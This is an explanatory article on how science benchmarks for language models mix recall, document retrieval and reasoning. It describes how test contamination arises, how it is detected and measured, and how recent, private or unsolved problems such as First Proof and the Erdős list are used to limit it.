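# Separating retrieval from reasoning when language models are tested on new science

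## What a correct answer to a science question can rest on

Language models are computer programs that learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions whose answers the testers already know, and usually report accuracy, the percentage of questions a model gets right. Accuracy on science benchmarks has climbed steeply, and on some of them the leading models now outscore people with PhDs in the subject. It is much less clear how useful these models are to a scientist who wants help with something new. A model can get a science question right by remembering the answer, finding it in a document, or working it out, and all three count equally toward accuracy.

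### One question, three routes

A test might ask how long a sample of the radioactive isotope iodine-131 takes to fall to one-eighth of its original activity. The answer is about 24 days, because iodine-131 has a half-life of about 8 days and falling to one-eighth takes three halvings, or 3 × 8 days.

A model may answer "24 days" because this common textbook exercise appeared in its training text with the solution, in which case it need not use any knowledge of radioactive decay. Or it may start from the half-life, remembered or looked up in a table, and work through the halvings. Or it may copy the figure from a hospital leaflet it has been given, which states that an eighth of the activity remains after 24 days.

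The difference shows only when the question changes. If it asks about one-sixteenth instead, a model that derives its answers adds one more halving and gets 32 days, while a model that had only the stored solution or the leaflet has no basis for an answer.

Accuracy alone cannot show how many answers a model remembered and how many it derived. Suppose a model takes a test without access to documents. Let m be the share of questions whose answers it remembers, and d the share of the remaining questions that it derives correctly. Its accuracy is then A = m + (1 − m)d. A score of 70% fits a model that remembers 70% of the answers and derives none (m = 0.7, d = 0), one that remembers none and derives 70% (m = 0, d = 0.7), and one that remembers 40% and derives half of the rest (m = 0.4, d = 0.5). Documents add a third unknown, the share of answers the model copies, and multiple-choice questions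 add lucky guesses. The tester needs a second measurement, because more careful grading still gives only one equation for two or more unknowns.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, take the same view of accuracy but add a case between remembering and deriving. One of their sample questions asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Answering "appeal to ignorance" requires having met the term, because nobody can work it out from the question. Another asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were, and the right option is "populated areas". A model could pick this without having stored the answer or taking any reasoning steps, since the association between "people" and "populated" may be enough. The same thing could happen with the iodine question. If the options were 3 hours, 24 days and 10 years, a model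 that loosely associates iodine-131 with days and weeks would pick correctly.

### Terms

*Parametric knowledge* is what a model has stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Recall* is bringing up parametric knowledge without an outside source. *Retrieval* is finding and extracting information from documents outside the model, whether the model searches for them or the tester provides them. *Reasoning* is combining facts and rules in steps to reach a conclusion that none of them states alone. In the iodine example, the half-life can come from recall or retrieval, and calculating the 24 days from it is reasoning.

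Researchers use "retrieval" inconsistently. Nwadike and colleagues describe memorization as "token-exact retrieval" (a token is a word or a fragment of one), meaning a process inside the model's weights. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), by researchers at ByteDance Seed and M-A-P, uses the word for selecting and extracting evidence from long documents. So "the model failed at retrieval" can mean that the model lacked a fact or that it overlooked one in a document it was given, and these faults have different remedies. From here on, "retrieval" refers only to outside documents and "recall" only to the weights, even where a source uses different terms.

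A model's *knowledge cutoff* is the date after which little or nothing entered its training data. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, lists the model's knowledge cutoff as April 2026 in its profile *GPT-6 Astra*. The model was therefore about five months behind the literature at release, and anything published after the cutoff has to reach it through documents.

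In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a common method, a system fetches documents that look relevant to the question and gives them to the model before it answers. This helps users, but it makes errors hard to trace. If the system fetches a page on iodine-125, a different isotope with a half-life of about 59 days, and the model answers 178 days, the model has reasoned correctly from the wrong page. If the system fetches the right page but the model multiplies the half-life by eight and answers 64 days, the error is in the reasoning. A right answer is no easier to interpret, because the model may have ignored a useless page and recalled the solution.

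*Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* criticizes most tests of document-based research for scoring a whole chain of operations at once (search, ranking, summarizing, fitting the passages together, reasoning) and usually returning a single verdict of correct or incorrect. Differences between two scores may then be due more to the choice of search tools than to the models. The paper contrasts these tests with closed-book ones, where the model gets no documents, and describes the closed-book score as a measure of parametric knowledge. That description is a bit too narrow, because the iodine question requires a derivation even without documents, so a closed-book score reflects reasoning as well as recall.

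### Two benchmarks that try to defeat searching

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored only 34% despite spending over half an hour on average with free use of the web. GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 questions, when the benchmark came out in 2023. The top score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is now 96.3%, for GPT-6 Astra.

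The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam. It has 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts and designed so that a quick web search won't answer them, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. When the exam launched, the best model scored 8.3%, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model of that name scored 74.2% with tools, as of November 2026.

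GPQA now barely separates the best models. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, includes a comparison in which six models from three companies all score between 92.6% and 96.0% on the Diamond questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the test from its main index as saturated. Even when models scored lower, their scores didn't show where their answers came from.

"Google-proof" describes questions that are hard for people to answer with a search engine. Skilled outsiders scored 34%, not far above the 25% expected from blind guessing, which is decent evidence that half an hour of looking things up does not get a person to the answer. It is not evidence about what a model holds in its weights, because the model's training text may include specialist papers that a searcher would fail to find or understand. The summary in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark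 Leaderboard* describes the exam's questions as requiring "genuine understanding rather than information retrieval". The exam's design supports that claim for quick web searches, but it does not rule out recall. Published questions can also end up in later training data, a problem that researchers call contamination. Models tested "with tools" can usually search the web and run code, so they could copy an answer they find online.

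Scale AI presents Humanity's Last Exam as a test of both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, so its single score deliberately mixes the two. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half classed as reasoning and half as knowledge. The firm's methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, specifies that models take this version without tools. Both changes are improvements, but whether a model reasons or recalls depends on its training as well as on the question. If a model trained on the solution to a hard proof, it can recall what it would otherwise have to work out.

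### Why the route matters for new research

A pharmacist who asks a model for the half-life of iodine-131 has little reason to care how the model got the number if it is right. When a chemist asks about a week-old preprint, the model's weights contain nothing about the preprint's results. Retrieval will supply what the preprint states, but the chemist probably wants to know something it does not state, such as whether the new result rules out an older mechanism. The model has to derive that answer. A benchmark score that comes largely from recall is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model will answer the chemist's question.

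In computer security, models have scored much lower on new material than on old. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. Past exposure to those vulnerabilities might have inflated the score, so OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities dated June to August 2026, after Astra's April cutoff. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5% on the original to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit, so these drops do not by themselves measure how much the models relied on memory. Even so, Astra's 100% was a poor predictor of its performance on new vulnerabilities.

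### Why the distinction is not clean

Every derivation uses remembered facts, so no test of reasoning can exclude recall entirely. For example, a model that is given the half-life of iodine-131 and asked when an eighth of a sample will remain must still recall what a half-life is, and that an eighth is a half of a half of a half. At most, a test might show whether the model had stored the particular conclusion or had to work it out.

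Models also learn methods. Nwadike and colleagues compare a hypothetical model that has seen three school-style math problems of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may need real multi-step work to solve a fourth problem, while the second may solve its 10,001st with something closer to "muscle memory", filling in a familiar pattern even though it has never seen that exact problem. They therefore set a stricter standard for reasoning than the definition above. They treat reasoning as a kind of search in which both the next step and the decision to stop depend on the results of earlier steps, so a well-drilled half-life exercise would not qualify.

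The stricter standard comes closer to what people hope for when they talk about models doing research, which is solving a kind of problem they haven't been trained on. But it is hard to apply, because an evaluator would have to know how many similar problems were in the model's training data, and outsiders rarely know that. The looser definition is easier to test, but it counts routine work as reasoning. So when a model does well on new material, it may only have applied a familiar method to unfamiliar facts. Much ordinary science consists of this, and a scientist may be glad of the help, but it is weaker evidence that the model could find a method of its own.

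### Two ways to get a second measurement

A tester can hold the reasoning fixed and vary the available facts by asking the model the same question several times, each time with different information attached. If the model fails the iodine question when given only the question, but succeeds once the tester adds "the half-life is 8 days", it was probably missing that fact. If it still fails, it is getting the steps wrong or does not know a rule it needs. The tester can also put the half-life in a ten-page document. A model that succeeds with the bare fact but fails with the document has trouble extracting the fact.

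Over a whole test, these comparisons become differences between scores. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right unaided, 75% with the necessary facts listed, and 55% with documents that contain those facts. Listing the facts raises the score by 45 points, but the score is 20 points lower when the model has to find them in documents. The model gets the remaining 25% of questions wrong even with the facts listed. A tester can learn much more from these scores than from the 55% alone, but must interpret them with some care because a listed fact is also a hint. The model can tell from the term "half-life" which rule to apply, for example, so part of the 45-point gain may come from learning how to start.

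A tester can also change the facts, for example by telling the model about an invented isotope with a half-life of 5 days and asking the same question. The steps stay the same but the correct answer becomes 15 days, so a model that answers 24 days is reciting from memory.

The other strategy is to keep the answer out of the model's reach. Testers can use results that appeared after the knowledge cutoff, questions that nobody has published, or problems that nobody has solved. They can also screen a set of questions and discard every one that a model answers unaided. If the answer was out of reach, the model can't have remembered or copied a correct response. That condition is hard to confirm, because new results often closely resemble older ones, and it is difficult to show that a model's training text contained nothing similar. Wrong responses are also less informative than under the first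 strategy, because the tester can't tell whether the model lacked a fact or failed to put together the facts it had.

Each strategy covers part of what the other misses, so some tests use both. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* does this with DeR2, a closed test drawn from recent theory papers. DeR2 includes only questions that a model failed without help, and it tests models on each question with four different amounts of information.

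## How test questions get into training data and how this is detected

Developers train language models on text from much of the public web, and the questions of most well-known benchmarks are on the web too. Contamination, the exposure of a model in training to test questions, their answers or close variants, can therefore happen without anyone intending it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, names three routes: a web page quotes the question, someone builds artificial training data from it, or a public dataset happens to include a benchmark's test questions. (Search agents can also come across answers on the web while they take a test, which is a separate problem.)

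Test material can enter at different stages of training. Pre-training on a very large collection of text produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into a chatbot or agent, using worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever scored well. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found signs of leakage in post-training when they tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. The instructions don't specify vocal ranges, but the hidden tests used for grading check for four particular ones. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four. It might have guessed them, since vocal ranges are fairly standard, but it listed apparent hidden rules for 34 of 66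 tasks, compared with only 6 for its predecessor.

### Copies, rewordings and practice questions

If the training text contains an exact copy of a question with its answer, the model may recall the answer instead of working it out. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *CleanScore*, measured how much this helps by training four models on 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic problems. The models gained 25 percentage points more on those questions than on comparable questions left out of training.

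The models also gained 19 points on unseen rewordings of the same questions. Evidently, much of what they had stored did not depend on the exact wording. For example, a model that has learned that an eighth of the iodine-131 remains after 24 days can use this fact however the tester phrases the question.

The training text may also contain only a paraphrase or translation of a question that the test uses in its original form. Opoku and Banahene cite earlier work in which a fairly small model, trained on reworded and translated test questions, matched far larger ones. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that solution fragments, discussion threads and text written by other models can also point to an answer after a developer has deleted every exact copy.

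In task contamination, the model has seen many questions of the same type but not the test question itself. Nwadike and colleagues use the term for cases where a benchmark's own practice examples are in the training data. The effect is the "muscle memory" of their hypothetical model that had seen 10,000 similar problems. Such a model also learns the conventions of the test. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, compare this to a contestant who has practiced on every past problem of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Unlike a working mathematician, the contestant knows that each assumption in a problem is needed and that the statement to prove is true.

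Developers often cause task contamination on purpose. GSM8K comes with a separate training set, and the developers of Qwen 2.5 trained on it after removing questions that overlapped heavily with the test. There is nothing dishonest about this, but the resulting score is weaker evidence that the model can solve kinds of problems it was not trained on.

### Searching the training text

A tester who has the training data can search it for pieces of the test questions. The usual unit is the n-gram, a run of n consecutive words or tokens. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which describes an open training dataset, sets out a typical procedure with 13-grams:

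1. Convert the test questions to lower case and remove very common words such as "the".
2. Cut what remains into overlapping runs of 13, and discard standard phrases such as exam instructions.
3. Discard any run that also occurs in the benchmark's practice questions.
4. Look for the remaining runs in every training document.

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) gives each question a score instead of a yes or no. It cuts the question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and computes

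η = (strings that occur in the training text) / (all strings in the question).

A question counts as clean if η is below 20%, dirty if it is 80% or more, and suspicious in between.

Developers who run such searches tend to report that very few training documents match test questions. In *K2-Horizon*, no part of the training data had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents, and *FLUX* (2026) reports 243 matching documents out of about 62 million. But the share of the test that leaked is what matters for a score, and a few documents can leak a lot of it because each can contain many questions. In *FLUX*, only 117 documents matched MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects), but they contained material from 322 MMLU items.

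Overlap search has two large gaps. Most companies do not publish their training data, so outsiders cannot run it on the leading models. It also misses reworded questions. *K2-Horizon* states that its search will not find a paraphrased or translated question.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) tries to close the second gap by searching for text with a similar meaning. The method converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then finds the training texts closest to each test question and has a language model judge check a sample of them. This still requires access to the training data. The paper could use the method on Olmo 3 because that model's data are public, but it searched only a 1% sample of the pre-training text, along with all the post-training data. The paper also found exact copies of several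 puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark.

### Asking the model to fill in the test

When the training data are secret, a tester can check whether the model can reproduce parts of the test. In a masking test, the tester hides part of a question and asks the model to restore it. In one version, the tester hides a wrong answer option, tells the model which option is correct, and asks for the exact text of the missing one. In the other, the tester blanks out a word in the question. Both versions need only ordinary access to a chatbot.

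Hiding a wrong option is the better test, since someone who knows the subject still wouldn't know which wrong answers the examiner invented. It can still mislead if the hidden option is easy to guess. If the visible options for the iodine question are 8, 16 and 24 days, 32 is a natural guess for the fourth. Blanked-out words are even easier to guess. Most readers could complete "a sample of the radioactive ______ iodine-131" without having seen the question before.

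Qin and colleagues used a stricter check on four base models. They gave each model a few solved questions and one new one, then let it keep writing after it answered. Some models continued with further questions from the same test, in the original order, with their options and correct answers. One also reproduced a typo. Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the question, all its options and its answer matched the original, ignoring capitalization and spacing. Since none of this text was in the input, a match is very hard to explain without exposure in training.

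The main exception was WinoGrande, whose questions come in nearly identical pairs, so a model can often produce one from the other. A tester also needs a base model that can be run without the usual stopping rules, which in practice means one with published weights. A model may have been trained on the test even if it recites none of it.

### Comparing the model's confidence

Zawalski and colleagues' method, CoDeC (Contamination Detection via Context), requires no training data and no written answers. It uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each token of a text. For each item x in a dataset, the tester:

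1. computes the average log-probability the model gives to the tokens of x on its own;
2. puts another item, chosen at random from the same dataset, in front of x and computes the average for x again;
3. subtracts the first figure from the second: Δ(x) = logprob(x with context) − logprob(x alone).

The score for a dataset of N items is the share for which the extra item made the model less confident:

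S = (1/N) Σ 1[Δ(xᵢ) < 0],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

CoDeC is based on the idea that a sample from an unfamiliar dataset helps the model by showing it what style and subject to expect. If the model was trained on the dataset, the sample adds little and can disrupt its recall of the memorized sequence. Zawalski and colleagues tested this on models with public training data. Given one dataset the model had seen and one it had not, CoDeC gave the seen dataset the higher score 99.9% of the time, compared with 89.6% for the best of three older methods.

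They treat scores above 80% as a strong warning, scores between 60% and 80% as ambiguous, and scores below 60% as generally no evidence of contamination. They also recommend comparing several models, because a very varied dataset can score high even when it is new to the model. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen3-4B with Pythia-1.4B, an older model whose training data predate the two mathematics benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Qwen3-4B scored 45.9% and Pythia 14.9%. On a set of grade-school science proofs, the scores were 9.6% and 0%.

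Senatorov and colleagues go too far in concluding that much of the MATH test is solvable by recall. The gap between the models is a reason for suspicion, but a score of 45.9% is below the usual warning level and does not mean that the model has memorized 45.9% of the questions.

CoDeC also responds to rewordings and closely related data, so it catches some contamination that overlap search misses, but a high score cannot show that the test itself was in the training data. It cannot be used with many commercial services because they do not reveal the probabilities it needs. It also failed completely on OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, which scored over 99% on every dataset because heavy chat training had made the model poor at continuing ordinary text.

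Post-training can also hide contamination from other detectors. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made contamination harder to detect in a model that had already been trained on test questions. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, several detectors then did little better than chance.

### Changing the question

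A tester can also alter a question and see what happens to the answer. If a number changes, as with the invented isotope, the old answer points to memory. If the tester rewords the question without changing its meaning, a model that reasons should still get it right, while one that memorized the wording may fail. (A more thorough version replaces all the facts with invented ones.)

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on grade-school mathematics problems after changing either a number or the wording. They used only problems that a model could already answer without writing out any steps, because memory is a likely explanation for those answers. After a number change, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems when it had to answer at once and to 20% when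 it could write out its reasoning. After a rewording, it answered 81% correctly at once and 99% with written reasoning. The model seems to have memorized some answers but worked out most of them. The 32% and 20% figures are upper limits on memorization, because the old answer was still correct for about a tenth of the changed problems, and because the model had ten attempts at each problem and one match was enough.

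A model that does worse on altered test questions may have memorized the originals, or the alteration may have made the questions harder. For *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) wrote 60 graduate economics problems and kept them private. Adding an irrelevant passage to each lowered the average accuracy of 38 models by 12.3 points. No model could have memorized these problems, so blaming contamination for the same drop on a public benchmark might well be wrong. Paraphrasing can also lower scores without contamination. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026), uncontaminated models did about 21 points worse on paraphrased questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtract an uncontaminated model's drop from the drop of the model being tested.

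Steady accuracy on reworded questions doesn't rule out leakage either. In Opoku and Banahene's experiment, 19 of the 25 points gained from leaked questions carried over to rewordings, so comparing the two versions would reveal only about 6. They estimate that such a comparison misses 76% of the effect, though the uncertainty is wide (50% to 113%).

### An audit of MMLU

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, combined three of these approaches. They drew nine MMLU questions from each of the 57 subjects, 513 in all, and tested six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-235B.

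Researchers searched the web for each test question and flagged it if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's 8-grams. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. In a second experiment, they hid a wrong answer option and counted the model as successful if it restored at least half of the option's words.

| Subject group | Questions | Found on the web with the answer | Hidden option at least half restored (average of six models) |
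|---|---|---|---|
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 171 | 18.1% | 55.9% |
| Professional subjects | 126 | 12.7% | 44.8% |
| Social sciences | 99 | 12.1% | 39.1% |
| Humanities | 117 | 10.3% | 38.0% |

Within the sciences, the web search flagged 55.6% of anatomy questions, 44.4% in both conceptual physics and electrical engineering, and 33.3% in both college physics and medical genetics. Each subject had only nine questions, so these percentages represent five, four and three questions, and the ranking of subjects means very little. The figure for the sciences as a whole is more reliable, but it shows only that the questions are available online, not that a model trained on them.

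Reddy and Karmakar also state that contamination adds about 5.4 points to science scores. They calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by an assumed constant of 0.4.

The headline figure, that 72.5% of questions trigger "memorization signals", combines partly restored options with correctly restored question words. A capable model can often produce either without having seen the test. Exact restoration of a wrong option is better evidence. Models did this 14.2% of the time on average, and Qwen3-235B did it 21.4% of the time, though some of those options may have been guessable.

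For the third experiment, GPT-4o rewrote 100 further questions from six subjects, either in different words or by describing key things indirectly instead of naming them. With indirect descriptions, accuracy fell by 8.3 points in biology, 13.5 in computer science and 5.1 in mathematics. The largest drops were in law and ethics, at 19.8 points each. The average fall is 7.0 points in the table by model but 11.5 in the table by subject, and the paper does not explain the difference. The experiment also did not test whether the indirect versions were simply harder.

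DeepSeek-R1 answered only 29% of the original questions correctly, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and never restored a hidden option or word exactly, yet it had the highest rate of partial matches. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a special form of memory, but a fault in how their software read the model's long responses would be a simpler explanation. The audit makes a good case that many MMLU questions are easy to find online and that models have memorized parts of some of them, but it does not establish how much this raises their scores.

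### How much scores rise

The recitation test by Qin and colleagues allows a better estimate for science. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 34.6% of GPQA's 448 questions with their options and answers. It scored 59.2% on GPQA, and Qin and colleagues calculate that its score would fall to 32.8% if every recited question counted as wrong.

That count is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those questions anyway. The same figures imply that it answered about 76% of the recited questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models in the comparison, which recited no complete GPQA questions, scored between 47.5% and 50.9% on the whole test. Contamination therefore probably raised ERNIE's score by about 9 points, not 26. This assumes that the recited questions were about as hard as the rest, and that the model had not memorized many others that it failed to recite.

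The leak was much larger on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but it seems to have made almost no difference to the score. ERNIE reproduced 85.4% of the questions from memory. Counting those as wrong cuts its score from 98.6% to 14.2%, but it answered 71 of the 73 remaining questions correctly. A leak can add little to a score when the model could have answered the questions anyway, and it matters more on hard questions such as GPQA's.

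Other results also suggest that contamination often changes scores less than people fear. In Qin and colleagues' comparison of four models across 20 benchmarks, two models lost only 1.3 and 1.5 points on average, even under the harsh count. Opoku and Banahene tested five open models on original and reworded questions from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. None did clearly better on the originals, although such comparisons miss much of the effect. Zawalski and colleagues tested more than 40 models and found few contamination scores near their warning level. The largest models tended to have the lowest scores.

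Xiao and Cheng reanalyzed answers that other researchers had collected, some of them from models deliberately trained on test questions. In those models, the advantage of the original wording over paraphrases was 18.7 points larger than in clean models. But ranking 47 public models by paraphrased questions gave almost the same order as ranking them by the originals, with a correlation of 0.997 (1 would mean an identical order). Paraphrases can fail to reveal contamination, but the correlation was still 0.972 when they used newly written questions instead. The models are from around the time of Llama 3 or earlier, so the result may not hold for current ones. For example, ERNIE falls from first to last of the four models under Qin and colleagues' count.

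Stable rankings help someone choose between models, but they are less useful to a scientist who wants to know how often a model will be right about unfamiliar material. Contamination shared by all the models can raise every score without changing the order.

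## Recent, unpublished and unsolved questions

Contamination is hard to detect and even harder to measure, so many evaluators try to prevent it by using questions that are newer than the model's knowledge cutoff, private or unsolved. Such questions make it unlikely that the model has stored the finished answer, but they do far less to stop it from using stored methods and partial results, which can make the answer easy to derive.

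### Papers from after the cutoff

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?*, describe HybridRAG-Bench, software that turns recent scientific papers into test questions. It works in four stages:

1. The software collects papers on a chosen subject from the preprint server arXiv. The user sets a time window that starts after the models' knowledge cutoffs.
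2. A language model extracts facts from the papers and links them into a knowledge graph. Each node of this network is a thing, such as a method or a dataset, and each link is a relation between two things.
3. The software picks a path through the graph. A language model then writes a question whose answer lies at the end of the path, drawing on the passages that support each link.
4. A judge model discards questions that the passages do not answer. Further checks remove unclear questions and those that refer to "this paper".

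Lin and colleagues used it to make 2,869 questions about reinforcement learning, public policy and bioinformatics. Some questions require a single link of the graph, and others require a chain of several. Counterfactual questions change one detail and ask how the outcome would differ. Open-ended questions ask for a short explanation. Three people checked a sample of 300 and judged 92% of the reference answers correct.

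The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B, a model with a cutoff of October 2023, on the reinforcement-learning questions. In one condition the model reasoned step by step without documents, and in the other it received passages that a standard search had picked from the papers.

| Type of question | Questions | Without documents | With retrieved passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 249 | 25.2% | 53.6% |
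| One link with a condition | 139 | 29.4% | 67.6% |
| Several links | 165 | 25.9% | 41.8% |
| Several links, difficult | 149 | 23.8% | 29.3% |
| Counterfactual | 114 | 87.0% | 48.5% |
| Open-ended | 47 | 50.6% | 85.1% |
| All | 863 | 35.3% | 50.4% |

Documents clearly help, and the best of the more elaborate retrieval systems raised this model's accuracy to 71.3%. But 35.3% without documents is high for a model that supposedly knows nothing about the papers. About a third of those correct answers come from counterfactual questions, whose reference answers are deliberately cautious, so a model can often match them by hedging sensibly, whatever the paper found. Excluding these questions, the model scores about 27% without documents and 51% with them, and these scores give a better estimate of what the papers contribute.

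The remaining 27% is still unexplained, but old facts in new papers are a likelier cause than leakage of the papers into training data. A 2025 paper on robot control will probably describe algorithms and datasets that have been standard for years, and a question about one of those counts as new only because of the paper's date. If the papers had leaked, models with later cutoffs should do better, but Qwen3-VL, a larger model with a cutoff in the second half of 2025, scored only 36.5% on the same questions. Testers can remove many questions about old facts by discarding any that a model answers unaided, as DeR2 does.

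A paper's main result can also appear long before the paper's date. Researchers give talks, post notes and write theses before they publish, and a journal article may follow its preprint by a year or more. A test made from June 2026 journal articles would probably include results that appeared in preprints before GPT-6 Astra's April cutoff. Dating each result by its first preprint reduces this problem, but it doesn't account for talks and notes, or for an older paper that proved the same thing in different terms.

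Even a well-dated test becomes outdated as newer models are trained on later data. Lin and colleagues tested three models, without giving them any documents, on questions about films and sports that other researchers had compiled in March 2024. On sports questions about fast-changing facts, accuracy was 3.8% for the model with a June 2023 cutoff, 11.6% for the one with an October 2023 cutoff, and 27.4% for the newest, which had a mid-2024 cutoff and was less than half the size of the others.

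Lin and colleagues argue that better reasoning cannot explain gains like these, because the newest model's rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, was only 6.7% higher than the oldest model's. But under the usual formula, that 84-point difference means voters would prefer the newer model about 62% of the time, which is a considerable improvement, so the comparison is weak evidence. The questions about fast-changing facts are much better evidence, because a model cannot work out a recent match result by reasoning.

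Tests that do not rely on dates also become less reliable over time. MuSiQue is a 2021 set of questions that each combine several simpler ones, and its designers meant them to be unanswerable without the accompanying texts. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SYNTHWORLDS* that Llama-3.3-70B now reaches an F1 score of over 26% without any texts. F1 gives partial credit for words that match the reference answer, so the score is not the percentage of questions answered correctly. Because the model can score this well without the texts, its score with them no longer measures only what it got from them.

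This can happen even if the questions never leaked, because a model that has stored the separate facts can combine them. Gu and colleagues also mention ToolQA, a 2023 benchmark that included arithmetic problems ChatGPT had got wrong. Newer models may have memorized many of the answers. Later models may be able to answer questions that an earlier one failed, so a test that relies on such failures needs new questions for each generation of models. Software like HybridRAG-Bench can generate them easily, but it also produces the guessable questions and old facts described above.

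### Problems kept private

In principle, a private test can stay in use longer. The best-known example in mathematics is Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days. Every answer is a whole number or a formula, so software can grade it. Models reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Todd had forecast 32% for the end of that year.

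OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to some of the "private" problems and solutions, as Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) note in *First Proof*. Epoch AI has the full set, and the public can see 12 examples. OpenAI's access is not evidence that it trained a model on the problems, but outsiders have to trust that it did not. Epoch AI can check by comparing how OpenAI's models do on problems OpenAI has seen and on equally hard problems it has not.

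Keeping a test secret also doesn't prevent task contamination. Abouzaid and colleagues observe that FrontierMath's short answers suit both automatic grading and reinforcement learning, so a developer could train a model on similar problems without seeing the test.

The First Proof project, run by university mathematicians, keeps its answers secret only until each test is over. Contributors supply questions from their own research that they have answered but not yet discussed in public. In February 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues released ten such questions with encrypted answers, which they decrypted about a week later. They allowed models to search the web, since a search should not find a proof that nobody has posted.

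They first tried about 20 candidate questions on several models and dropped any for which a model found an earlier answer that the contributor didn't know about. Despite these precautions, a very short sketch of one proof was already online. Martin Hairer, who contributed that question, from mathematical physics, had posted the sketch on his homepage some time earlier. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro quoted it and wrongly described it as a detailed proof.

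Screening questions this way risks leaking them, because the tester has to send them to the companies that run the models. For the first batch, the mathematicians turned off the setting that shares chats for training, but Google still kept the chats for three days and OpenAI for 30. For the second, described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), they used only services that retained nothing. That ruled out ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was one of the four systems in the final test and the main model behind two of the others. The models used for screening instead may have missed related papers that the tested systems could find.

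Two candidate problems for the second batch failed the screening. A model immediately reduced one to a published result, and a model searching for the other found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. In both cases the contributor had apparently not noticed how close published work came to solving the problem.

In June 2026, at least one of the four systems solved 7 of the 10 problems in the second batch. First Proof (2026), which published the third batch's results in October, reports that each problem in that batch was solved by at least one of five systems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own. ProofCouncil, academic software that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine.

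Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, a score of 7 out of 10 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A larger set would be hard to assemble, because a mathematician may come up with only a few suitable questions a year. Each question can be used only once, because after the results appear, the problems and their solutions are on the web for the next models to train on.

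### Problems nobody had solved

No one can leak the answer to a truly unsolved problem, but it is hard to know that a problem is unsolved. Many tests draw on the hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom, who keeps the list of problems on a website, replied that "open" there meant only that he knew of no solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers that already contained the answers. Weil deleted the post. The search was useful because it found papers Bloom didn't know about, but GPT-5 had retrieved the solutions rather than derived them.

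Other lists have needed similar corrections. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems, reports that a second review removed one problem because its answer was already in the literature. Four more problems changed from open to solved during 2026, including whether the number ζ(5) is irrational.

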